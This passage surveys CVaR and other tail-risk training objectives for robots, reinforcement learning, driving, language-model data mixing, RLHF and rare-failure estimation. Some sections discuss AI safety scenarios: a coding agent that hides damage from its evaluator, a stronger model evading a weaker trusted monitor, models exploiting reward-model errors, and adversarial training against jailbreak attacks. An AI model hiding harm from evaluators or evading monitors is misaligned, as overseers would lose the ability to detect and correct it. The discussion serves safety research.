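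The planner first finds a long route that balances the cells' CVaRs against distance. A second planner then plans the next few movements, starting from the best of a set of candidates that includes the previous plan, turns and braking. If it finds no good solution, it uses the collision-free candidate with the lowest objective value. If every candidate collides, the robot slows down as much as possible. A trapped robot can also raise α step by step, accepting more risk, until it finds a route.

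In 50 simulations on random maps, each with a goal 8 m away, the robot took shorter paths at α = 0.95 and made long detours at α = 0.05. These results show that α controls the robot's caution, but the simulations assumed perfect knowledge of its position, so they don't show how well the system handles localization errors.

*STEP* (2021) reports a hardware test in which a four-legged Spot robot covered 420 m of a lava tube in 24 minutes. In the DARPA final, the robots crossed narrow corridors, a stairway that was a hidden drop for wheeled robots, a low cave opening and piles of loose rock. Dixit and Fan's team report that the system planned safe paths through all of these, and that the software typically used about one processor core. These results are good evidence that a robot can plan with CVaR in real time on difficult ground.

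The tests give little evidence that CVaR itself prevented accidents. The results show maps and paths, but no failure rates or comparison with an average-cost planner on the same course. Other parts of the system also helped, such as backing up when the robot tilted too far. STEP plans only for static terrain, so it can't account for falling debris or rubble that shifts under the robot.

### Learning to stay within a limit

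A reinforcement-learning agent can learn a policy that meets a CVaR limit instead of solving a new problem at every step. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, turned the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

expected cost + λ · { t + (1/α) · E[(safety cost − t)₊] − δ }

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm adjusts t towards the VaR, changes the policy to lower the whole expression, and raises λ if the CVaR is above δ or lowers it if below. The step sizes make t change fastest and λ slowest, so each quantity can settle before the next one moves much. Chow and colleagues proved that the method converges to a locally optimal policy. A second version updates the policy at every step and tracks the accumulated safety cost, so it avoids the faulty risk-level decomposition.

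Their tests used simulated business decisions, not robots. In one, a buyer chooses when to buy goods whose price doubles or halves at random. They compared a CVaR limit of 3 at α = 0.05 with a chance constraint that allows a cost of 3 or more in at most 5% of episodes. In the table, "Actor-critic" is the version that learns at every step.

| Algorithm | Limit | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
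| Policy gradient | None | 1.18 | 4.01 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Policy gradient | Chance constraint | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Actor-critic | None | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic | Chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |

The last row shows the weakness of chance constraints in a trained policy. The policy's VaR is below 3, but the average cost of its worst 5% of episodes is higher than that of the policy trained without any limit. With policy gradients, the two kinds of limit gave almost the same result.

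The policy gradient method was also more cautious than the limit required. It reached a CVaR of 2.00 when 3 was allowed, and its mean cost was 70% higher than without a limit. Chow and colleagues attribute the unused allowance to the algorithm settling on a local optimum. In their other test, which involved choosing advertisements for website visitors, the worst 5% of returns had to average at least 0.12, and the policy gradient method came close to that limit with 0.126.

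Worst-case soft actor-critic applied this idea to simulated robots and was first tested in Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks. It uses a neural network to learn the distribution of future safety costs, calculates CVaR from that distribution, and adjusts a penalty weight in the same way. According to *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), it violated constraints less often than methods that limit the average cost. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) notes that it works only in continuous spaces.

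*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) adjusts the penalty using the CVaR of recent episodes' costs. If the limit is 25, the average cost is 20 and the CVaR is 60, it would increase the penalty, whereas a method based on the average would relax it. Its agent had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 simulated tasks, and in tasks that limit a robot's speed, it cut costs by 19% to 63% compared with leading earlier methods. The danger in these tasks is frequent, as in the maze and walking benchmarks, so the gains are weak evidence about rare accidents.

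### Automated driving and the model of other road users

In 2025 and 2026, automated driving researchers mostly calculate CVaR over predictions of what other road users will do. In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026), a learned model generates several possible futures. At each time step, the planner sorts them by how far the car would intrude on the required safety distance and averages the largest intrusions.

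The computed CVaR is only as accurate as the predictions behind it. Suppose a pedestrian has a 3% chance of stepping into the road and overlapping the car's planned path by 1 m. At α = 0.05, the true CVaR is 0.03 · 1/0.05 = 0.6 m. If the model estimates the chance at 0.1%, the planner calculates a CVaR of 0.02 m and keeps the planned path. Even with the correct probability, a sample of 50 futures would not include the pedestrian stepping out about 22% of the time.

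People also respond to the car. Another driver may yield if the car edges forward and speed up if it hesitates, so the distribution of possible futures depends on the car's plan. In Hakobyan and Yang's method, obstacles move the same way whatever the car does, and the ball covers errors from having few samples, not reactions to the car. *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2024) ties the size of the uncertainty set to confidence in the behavior model, to protect against the model being wrong. This helps only if confidence falls when the model is wrong.

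*When to Probe and When to Act* (2026), published in November, also makes the safety margin depend on confidence. The worst clearances must average at least

h + κ · (1/β − 1),

where h is the basic margin, κ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and β measures how clear the car's belief about the situation is. At β = 1 the margin is h, at β = 0.5 it is h + κ, and at β = 0.25 it is h + 3κ. Meeting the requirement keeps the probability of a safety violation at or below α, but only under the belief model, which is a normal distribution. An unclear belief makes the car keep more distance, while a confident but mistaken one doesn't.

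Observed outcomes can reveal errors in a model's predictions. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calculates the CVaR of the clearance for each candidate trajectory, then calibrates the whole procedure against what other road users did. If the predicted clearance exceeded the actual clearance by more than 30 cm in only 5% of recorded cases, for instance, subtracting 30 cm from each prediction would correct for most overestimates. The correction relies on new traffic resembling the recorded traffic, so it may fail in a city with different driving habits.

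A developer can also search for dangerous reactions during training. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) fine-tunes a driving planner against a learned traffic model that generates two adversarial versions of each scene. If the worse version has a probability of 2%, CVaR at α = 0.1 gives it 20% of the training weight. Reactions that the traffic model never generates get no weight.

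## Tail objectives in training language models

A language model learns first from large amounts of text (pretraining) and then from examples, human preferences or automatic scores (fine-tuning). At either stage, a developer who wants to train on the worst case has to decide what counts as one case:

| What counts as one case | What a worst-case objective protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
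| A text source or topic | Users whose kind of text is rare in the training data | Harmful responses on common topics |
| A prompt | Unusual or hostile requests | Rare bad responses to ordinary requests |
| A group of annotators | People whose preferences differ from the majority's | Harm that every group overlooks |
| A sampled response | Users who happen to get one of the worst responses to their prompt | Differences in how dangerous the prompts are |

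### Rare topics in the training text

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment. Researchers often report its loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the mean log loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that adding text can make a model worse. Perplexity on new Yelp reviews was 32 for a model trained only on Yelp reviews and 43 for one trained on a mix of 10% reviews and 90% news.

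Applying CVaR to individual sentences made the problem much worse. At α = 0.2, perplexity on reviews rose above 80 for every mix, because the highest-loss sentences included garbled ones unlike any real test data.

Oren and colleagues applied CVaR's cap to whole topics. A clustering algorithm sorts the sentences into ten topics, and training keeps a running average of each topic's loss. Starting with the highest-loss topic, each topic gets up to 1/α times its usual weight until the weights add up to 1. For example, suppose three topics, ranked from worst to best, make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the text. At α = 0.2, their weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

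The ranking also has to account for how predictable each topic is. Suppose the model's loss is 5.0 on news, where the best possible is 4.9, and 4.2 on reviews, where the best possible is 3.5. Reviews have more room for improvement even though their loss is lower. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the best possible loss, which they get from a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on news.

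When reviews made up 10% of the training mix, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase caused by the added news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Small values of α made training unstable, so the researchers never set α below 0.2. Choosing the wrong α raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points.

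### Using a small model to set data proportions

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the training data for a larger model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mix of text sources, called domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. Each domain's loss is its excess loss, meaning how much worse the proxy does than the reference model. Record the average weight of each domain over the whole run.
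3. Use those averages as the data proportions for a large model, and train it on the average loss.

The large model's objective is therefore not robust at all. Group DRO only determines how much of each kind of text it gets.

The main experiment used The Pile, a public collection of 22 domains, with small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. The new proportions lowered perplexity in all 22 domains and raised average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 points. The large model reached the baseline's accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

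An improvement in every domain means that the default mix was inefficient, so the model didn't have to get worse on common text to get better on rare text. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the easiest and hardest domains need few examples, and that what a model learns from the domains in between carries over to the others.

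The algorithm may also favor varied text because it counts only the tokens (words or word fragments) on which the proxy does worse than the reference model. If the proxy's loss is 1 higher on one token and 1 lower on the next, the average excess is 0.5, even though the two models have the same average loss.

The method's success doesn't seem to depend on solving the DRO problem well. The 1-billion-parameter proxy had higher perplexity than an ordinary model of the same size in all 22 domains. Its domain weights still improved an 8-billion-parameter model, but less than the smaller proxy's weights did. They also emphasized a different web dataset, so the method can produce different weights from the same data.

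### Later tests of DoReMi

Later researchers have mostly found smaller gains or none. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) found that one set of DoReMi weights gave about 2.5% lower perplexity than The Pile's default proportions and another did no better than the default, and concluded that the weights don't transfer between models. In *Aioli* (2024), no existing data-mixing method consistently beat the simple baseline of stratified sampling, and some did up to 6.9 perplexity points worse.

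*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compared DoReMi with the data proportions of OLMo, an open language model. At the largest training budget, the better version of DoReMi, which used proportional weights, had a higher loss on four of five evaluations and a nearly equal loss on the fifth. On mathematics, its loss was 1.47, compared with 1.18 for OLMo's proportions. With uniform weights, DoReMi's loss on mathematics was 2.42.

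*HERMES* (2026) divided its text into 256 groups and compared DoReMi's weights with equal weights. DoReMi lowered average accuracy by 0.010 to 0.026 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in three of four comparisons and tied in the fourth. Some of these differences are within noise, and the paper doesn't generalize from them.

One likely reason for the mixed record is that the weights depend on choices that have little to do with the data:

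- **Length of the proxy run.** In *Chameleon* (2025), DoReMi's weight on arXiv papers was 0.251 after 1,000 steps and 0.057 after 10,000. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) also found that the weights oscillate during training.
- **Quality of the reference model.** *TANDEM* (2026) found that DoReMi did poorly when data were limited. The suspected cause is a reference model that overfits the small domains, so that its losses no longer show how hard they are.
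- **Concentration on one domain.** In *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026), DoReMi put 61% of the weight on one of eight types of mathematics problem during fine-tuning, and the resulting model did worse than one trained with the paper's own method.

Most of these papers introduce a competing method, and DoReMi may have been tuned less carefully than the new method. Even so, the original 2.6-fold speedup is best read as a gain over one hand-chosen mix, and the same speedup should not be expected on other data.

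### Preferences that differ between groups

After pretraining, developers often train a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that an annotator preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. Its loss on a pair is −ln p, where

p = σ(β · [ln(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]).

Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, π₀ is the same probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training raises p by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

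A group-robust version minimizes the highest mean loss of any annotator group. Suppose one group with 80% of the annotators prefers response A, and another with the remaining 20% prefers B. Average-loss training gives A a p of 0.8, so the majority's loss is 0.22 and the minority's is 1.61. Group DRO gives both responses a p of 0.5, so both groups have a loss of 0.69. But p is 0.5 exactly when the two responses keep their original relative probabilities, so the model has learned nothing from the disagreement. Group DRO is more useful when the groups care about different prompts, or when some third response would satisfy both.

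Inconsistent labels cause a similar problem to hard topics. If 30% of a group's labels are flipped at random, no model can get that group's mean loss below 0.61. Group DRO will then give this group more weight than one whose loss is 0.4 but could be 0.1. Minimax regret avoids this by subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss, much as topic CVaR does. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the idea to post-training. *TPO* (2026) instead builds DPO into a three-level DRO problem, to prepare the model for data unlike its training data.

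Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) tested a related method against attacks in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. They built on methods that alter the numerical representation of a harmful prompt to make a harmful response more likely, then train the model to prefer a safe response anyway. One of these, CAPO, uses a preference loss similar to DPO's. They replaced CAPO's average loss with the worst case over a KL ball, and their algorithm adjusts during training how strongly the weights favor the hardest examples.

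This change to CAPO reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr-7B and from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral-7B. The gains were smaller where the original method already stopped most attacks. On Llama-3-8B, with a different base method, one version reduced attack success to zero, but the model's score on simple harmless requests dropped to 65%. A second version kept this score close to the baseline's and reduced attack success from 6.3% to 4.5%.

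Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on only 40 harmful requests. Zero successes in 40 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so the lowest success rates in the study don't show that an attack has become impossible.

### Training on the worst responses to each prompt

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the preference labels to train a reward model, which then scores new responses. Fine-tuning maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a prompt x and response y, the penalized score is

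G(x, y) = reward(x, y) − β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

In 2024, Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues introduced risk-averse RLHF, which maximizes the CVaR of G for each prompt, averaged over prompts. Their algorithm updates the model on the sampled responses with the lowest rewards. Each model is trained for a single α, so a developer who wants several levels of caution has to train several models.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes α as an input. Its objective is the CVaR of G, averaged over prompts and values of α. To calculate it, they use the threshold formula for returns and train a small network to predict the threshold from the prompt and α. Training raises the predicted threshold if fewer than a fraction α of the sampled responses score below it, and lowers it if more do. With 32 responses and α = 0.25, the threshold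 does not change when eight responses score below it.

The value of α also changes the language model itself. A second small network uses α to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different words. This added about 1% to the 70 million parameters of Pythia-70M. Stating α in the prompt instead worked less well.

Liu and colleagues trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the values in between. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 responses and averaged the lowest scores. The table gives these averages for the worst 20% of responses. Higher is better for safety and positive sentiment, and lower is better for toxicity.

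| Training | Pythia-70M, safety | Pythia-70M, positive sentiment | Pythia-70M, toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | 0.52 | 0.460 | −2.70 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 0.29 | 0.292 | 5.68 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 0.66 | 0.105 | 8.59 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.2 | 8.58 | 0.68 | 0.104 | 8.63 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 0.67 | 0.105 | 8.68 |

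The single model performed about as well as a separate model trained for α = 0.2. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern for Pythia-2.8B. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models worked less well, with a safety score of 7.20 on Pythia-70M. Liu and colleagues explain that such an average can't produce behavior that is rare in both models. If one model nearly always refuses and the other nearly always complies, a careful partial answer with a 1% probability under each has only about a 5% probability after averaging.

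None of the baselines is ordinary RLHF. The closest available substitute is training at α = 0.9, so comparing it with α = 0.1 is more informative about the value of a tail objective. On film reviews, training at α = 0.9 raised the average score of the worst 80% of responses from 0.57 to 0.89, but lowered that of the worst 20% from 0.52 to 0.29. Tail training is meant to prevent this sacrifice, although the results varied widely between runs. Training at α = 0.1 protected the worst 20% but scored a lower 0.79 on the worst 80%. On the safety task, the model trained at α = 0.1 did better on both measures.

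The Llama results need independent replication. Five Llama models were trained at fixed values of α and each tested at four values, which gives 20 safety scores. Of these, 18 are exactly 0.11 higher than the corresponding Pythia-70M scores, and the other two are 0.12 higher. Such a regular difference is surprising, because scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2 and the Llama model is over 100 times as large as Pythia-70M. Until someone explains or reproduces this pattern, the Llama table adds little to the evidence from the smaller models.

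### Why the worst response to each prompt may not be the worst overall

Averaging CVaR over prompts weights every prompt equally, so a small improvement on many ordinary prompts can count for more than a large improvement on one dangerous prompt. Suppose the worst fifth of responses to each of 99 ordinary prompts are slightly rude, with a harm of 1, while the worst fifth of responses to one dangerous prompt have a harm of 50. The average is (99 · 1 + 50)/100 = 1.49. Reducing the harm of the rude responses from 1 to 0.4 lowers the average by 0.59, while eliminating the dangerous responses lowers it by only 0.50.

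Computing CVaR over all prompts and responses together would change the priorities. The dangerous responses make up 0.2% of the total, so at α = 0.002 they fill the whole tail and the rudeness has no effect on the objective.

Pooling responses from different prompts requires scores that are comparable between prompts, and ordinary preference data don't provide them. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt leaves those differences unchanged, but it could move that prompt's responses out of the pooled tail. Developers would need absolute ratings of harm, or some other way to put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

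### When the reward model is wrong

The tail contains the responses with the lowest scores, which aren't always the most harmful. Suppose that 1% of responses are toxic, and a classifier detects 80% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. About 71% of the flagged responses are then harmless. Tail training would mainly teach the model to avoid these false positives, for instance by not using medical terms or quotations. The toxic responses that the classifier missed may have high scores and never enter the tail.

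Errors in the human labels can have a similar effect, because CVaR gives the worst outcomes up to 1/α times their usual weight. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* bounds the total performance lost during learning, with one term for ordinary uncertainty, proportional to 1/√α, and another for deliberately reversed labels, proportional to 1/α. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first term by about 3.2 and the second by 10. To reduce the effect of bad labels, the paper's method gives less weight to comparisons where the current reward estimate is most uncertain. The theory assumes linear rewards, so it doesn't directly apply to language models.

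Liu and colleagues trained and tested with the same kind of automatic score, and they acknowledge that a model could exploit the score's errors. As a check, they had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rate the safety of the Pythia-70M responses. Gemma never rated the original model safer than the risk-conditioned one on the safety task, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single scorer. But neither safety measure shows whether the responses are useful, and a model can be safe by writing harmless nonsense.

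### Using the tail to improve reasoning

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang et al., 2025) uses a tail objective to make models better at solving problems. During training, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The standard algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of several responses to the same question. If all the responses are wrong, as happens on the hardest questions, their rewards are equal and the question has no effect on the update.

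RiskPO combines responses to several questions into a bundle and scores the bundle by its number of correct answers. It gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles, normal weight to those in the middle, and none to the best. With five questions in a bundle, scores range from 0 to 5, so ties are less of a problem. But if the model never answers one of the questions correctly, the bundle's score depends only on the other four and carries no information about how to solve that one. The updates for the unsolved question are no longer zero, but they cancel out on average.

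The objective is also meant to keep the model exploring. Ordinary training tends to make responses less varied because it keeps reinforcing successful ones that were already likely. RiskPO weakens this effect by treating all bundles above the upper cutoff alike. Ren and colleagues report that RiskPO beat GRPO and its variants on mathematics, coding and problems with images, whether the model had one attempt or several. The tail here consists of unsolved problems, so these results aren't evidence about harmful behavior.

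### Sampling more cautiously without retraining

Tail objectives can also guide a trained model while it generates. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) applies one to diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise. At each step, the method draws several candidates and favors those with a low expected cost, where the cost is a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR. With equal weights and α = 0.05, each unit of cost above the CVaR threshold counts 21 times as much as a unit below it.

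In tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion, this method improved the worst outcomes while keeping the average competitive, as measured by how well the images compress and how attractive they look. The model's parameters don't change, so a user can adjust the caution without retraining, but each image takes more computation because of the extra candidates.

### How large the tests have been

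The main experiments described here use models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest models in use. DoReMi has the clearest published link to a frontier developer, since most of its authors worked at Google DeepMind. Its results come from experimental models, and it uses group DRO to choose data, not to make the final model safer. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) later compared another way of choosing data with DoReMi.

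The tails used in training are also wide. The narrowest tail for the risk-conditioned model was the worst 10% of responses, with 32 responses sampled per prompt. A harmful response with a probability of one in a thousand would appear in only about 3% of these sets of 32.

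## Judging whether tail training prevents catastrophic AI failures

A catastrophic failure must not happen even once, but most tests of tail training involve failures that happen often. For a tail objective to make catastrophic failures less likely, five conditions have to hold:

- The failure, or something close to it, occurs in training.
- The loss function gives it a large loss.
- Other errors don't crowd it out of the tail.
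- The correction generalizes to versions of the failure that training didn't include.
- The model's behavior in training predicts its behavior in deployment.

### How much a rare catastrophe counts

Suppose that a failure has a probability of one in a million and a loss of 100, and that ordinary bad outcomes with losses near 2 fill the rest of the worst 1%. At α = 0.01, the failure adds

0.000001 · 100/0.01 = 0.01

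to a CVaR of about 2.01. Reducing the ordinary losses from 2 to 1.99 would lower CVaR by about as much as eliminating the catastrophe.

The failure would need a loss of about 20,000 to count as much as all the ordinary bad outcomes together. The 0.01 is an average over possible training sets, because the support limit means the failure gets no weight in a set that doesn't contain it. Label errors can take further weight away from it.

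### When the loss misses the harm

A tail objective ranks outcomes by their recorded loss, so it inherits any mistake in the reward. In risk-averse RLHF, for example, a dangerous response that the reward model scores highly never enters the tail.

Tail training can even favor hidden damage over visible damage. Consider a coding agent with two methods that cause the same serious damage once in 1,000 runs. With method A, the evaluator notices the damage and records a loss of 100 for that run and 1 for every other run. Method B is slower but hides the damage, so the evaluator records a loss of 1.5 for every run.

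| Method | Average recorded loss | CVaR at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A, visible damage | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| B, hidden damage | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Average-loss training selects A, while CVaR training selects B. If training also found a safe method with a loss of 1.4, CVaR training would select it, but average-loss training would still select A. A tail objective thus puts more pressure on the model to avoid recorded damage, which is good only if hiding damage from the record isn't easier for the model than preventing it.

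The Alignment Research Center's essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses how to build a better detector of catastrophic actions. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine the actions a stronger model proposes, with extra time and the chance to question that model. If the weaker AI recognizes only a few of the catastrophic actions, the measured failure rate will be too low, but it may still reveal a dangerous model. If the stronger model knows of catastrophic actions that the weaker AI can never recognize, it can cause harm while appearing safe. The essay acknowledges that nobody at the center yet knew how to build a good enough detector.

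### Supplying the rare cases

The case for tail training is strongest when a developer can make rare failures much more common in training. If a simulator or an adversary raises a catastrophic failure's frequency from one in a million to one in 1,000, the failure's contribution to CVaR at α = 0.01 rises from 0.01 to 10. Ordinary bad outcomes then contribute only 1.8, so training concentrates on the catastrophe. This works only if the developer doesn't reweight the extra cases back to their real frequency.

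Experiments support part of this case. Group DRO improved accuracy on known weak groups, and CeSoR's driving agent avoided the rare collisions that an agent trained on average return had. But these dangers were known to the researchers in advance and were far more common than one in a million.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tested whether people could find failures that a developer hasn't thought of. They built a system that continues short stories, and they treated any continuation in which a character was injured as a catastrophe. A language model wrote the continuations, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to contain an injury.

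Contractors then looked for descriptions of injuries that the classifier accepted, and the researchers added these to the training data, along with automatic paraphrases of some. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

| Measure | Original classifier | After all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
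| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

After the training, contractors took about twice as long to find a failure, and the failures they found tended to be less serious, such as a passage that only implied a death. The researchers found more serious failures with other strategies, so the times in the table depend partly on who was searching.

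The ordinary test data couldn't show whether the classifier had become more reliable. It missed two of 2,447 examples, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.26%, and a version from an earlier round missed three. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the low miss rate to a very strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations with little effect on the quality of the stories. They also trained the classifier without a tail objective, so the experiment is evidence about using adversaries to produce rare cases, not about CVaR or DRO.

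Searching for failures can't prove that none remain. Suppose each new kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the one before. If the model then encounters 1,000 times as many situations in deployment as it did in testing, about ten more kinds of failure will appear, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. The Alignment Research Center adds that some users will search for failures deliberately, possibly with more resources than the developer's testers had.

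### How many failure-free trials are enough

A developer could try to show that failures are rare simply by running many trials. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer needs a test that a model with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000,000.

All three million trials have to be free of failures. With one failure, the developer would need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

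A failure rate of one in a million may still be far too high. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If that rate applied to all of them, there would be 2,500 failures a day.

Suppose a developer wants the chance of any failure in N uses to be below 5%. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the chance of a failure in N uses could be as high as about 3N/n. Keeping that below 5% requires about 60N trials, more than any developer can run for a widely used model.

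The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always causes the failure, and the developer samples 3,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The test has three million trials, but there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 prompts causes the failure. In that case, the developer would report a failure rate below one in a million when the true rate is 100 times higher.

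### Estimating rare behavior from fewer samples

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate small probabilities with fewer trials. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small language models and outputs that had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the output more common and then weights the samples to correct for the change, as CeSoR does for dangerous episodes.

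Importance sampling still has to find inputs that produce the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that in tests on similar small models, such searches often found no inputs that produced the rarest outputs, so the estimate was zero.

Their own method works with the model's internal activations and splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a one-in-a-million probability is the product of six one-in-ten probabilities. The method often did better than the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which may be the better kind of error for a catastrophic risk.

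*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to chat models with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The paper first showed that one answer per prompt is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when 10,000 answers were sampled for each.

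To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they changed the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and reweighted the results. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

They also found that a seemingly harmless change of wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 28%. The higher figure is easy to check, but their comparison runs of 10,000 samples are too small to confirm the lower one. If a correction works for one wording, that is therefore weak evidence that it works for others.

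Liu and colleagues' method does not need an unsafe version. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones. It copies responses from rare groups, drops some from common groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however the groups are formed, but good groups make it more precise.

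On a small story-writing model, the best version in the main comparison was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The true probability of a toxic story was about 1.2 in 100,000. The estimates averaged 1.3 in 100,000 with a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, so a single run could be badly wrong. In the main results for Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, far above one in a million.

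The method has another advantage when the definition of harm changes. After Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, the better versions of their method reused the old samples and still came within about 2% of the reference value. Angell and colleagues' method came out 58% too low, because its samples concentrated on the original kind of harm.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

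Those methods mostly estimate the risk of a given prompt, while a deployment contains many prompts that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the worst of these will be. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each test prompt and fit a trend to the ten highest values. In this trend, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

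| Number of prompts | −ln p | Highest probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

The numbers in the table are illustrative. In the real tests, 86% of the misuse forecasts from 900 to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of the misuse tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than the probability of any harmful answer.

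The forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behavior or attackers adapt to the model. Like the extrapolated CVaR in the delivery robot example, the trend can miss a failure with a different cause from the failures in the data.

### Training on an estimate instead of a sample

A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure. With importance sampling, this is essentially the same as adversarial training, as Wu and Hilton point out, because the estimate depends on the failures that the search has found. An estimate that didn't require any examples of the failure could avoid the support limit.

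Such estimates are possible in principle. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. In their experiments, though, methods that extrapolated from the model's activations did worse than importance sampling.

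*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) made more progress on a simpler problem. They studied small networks with random weights and calculated how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their probability estimates had errors below 30% for events as rare as about one in 570,000. With the same amount of computation, plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero for events that rare.

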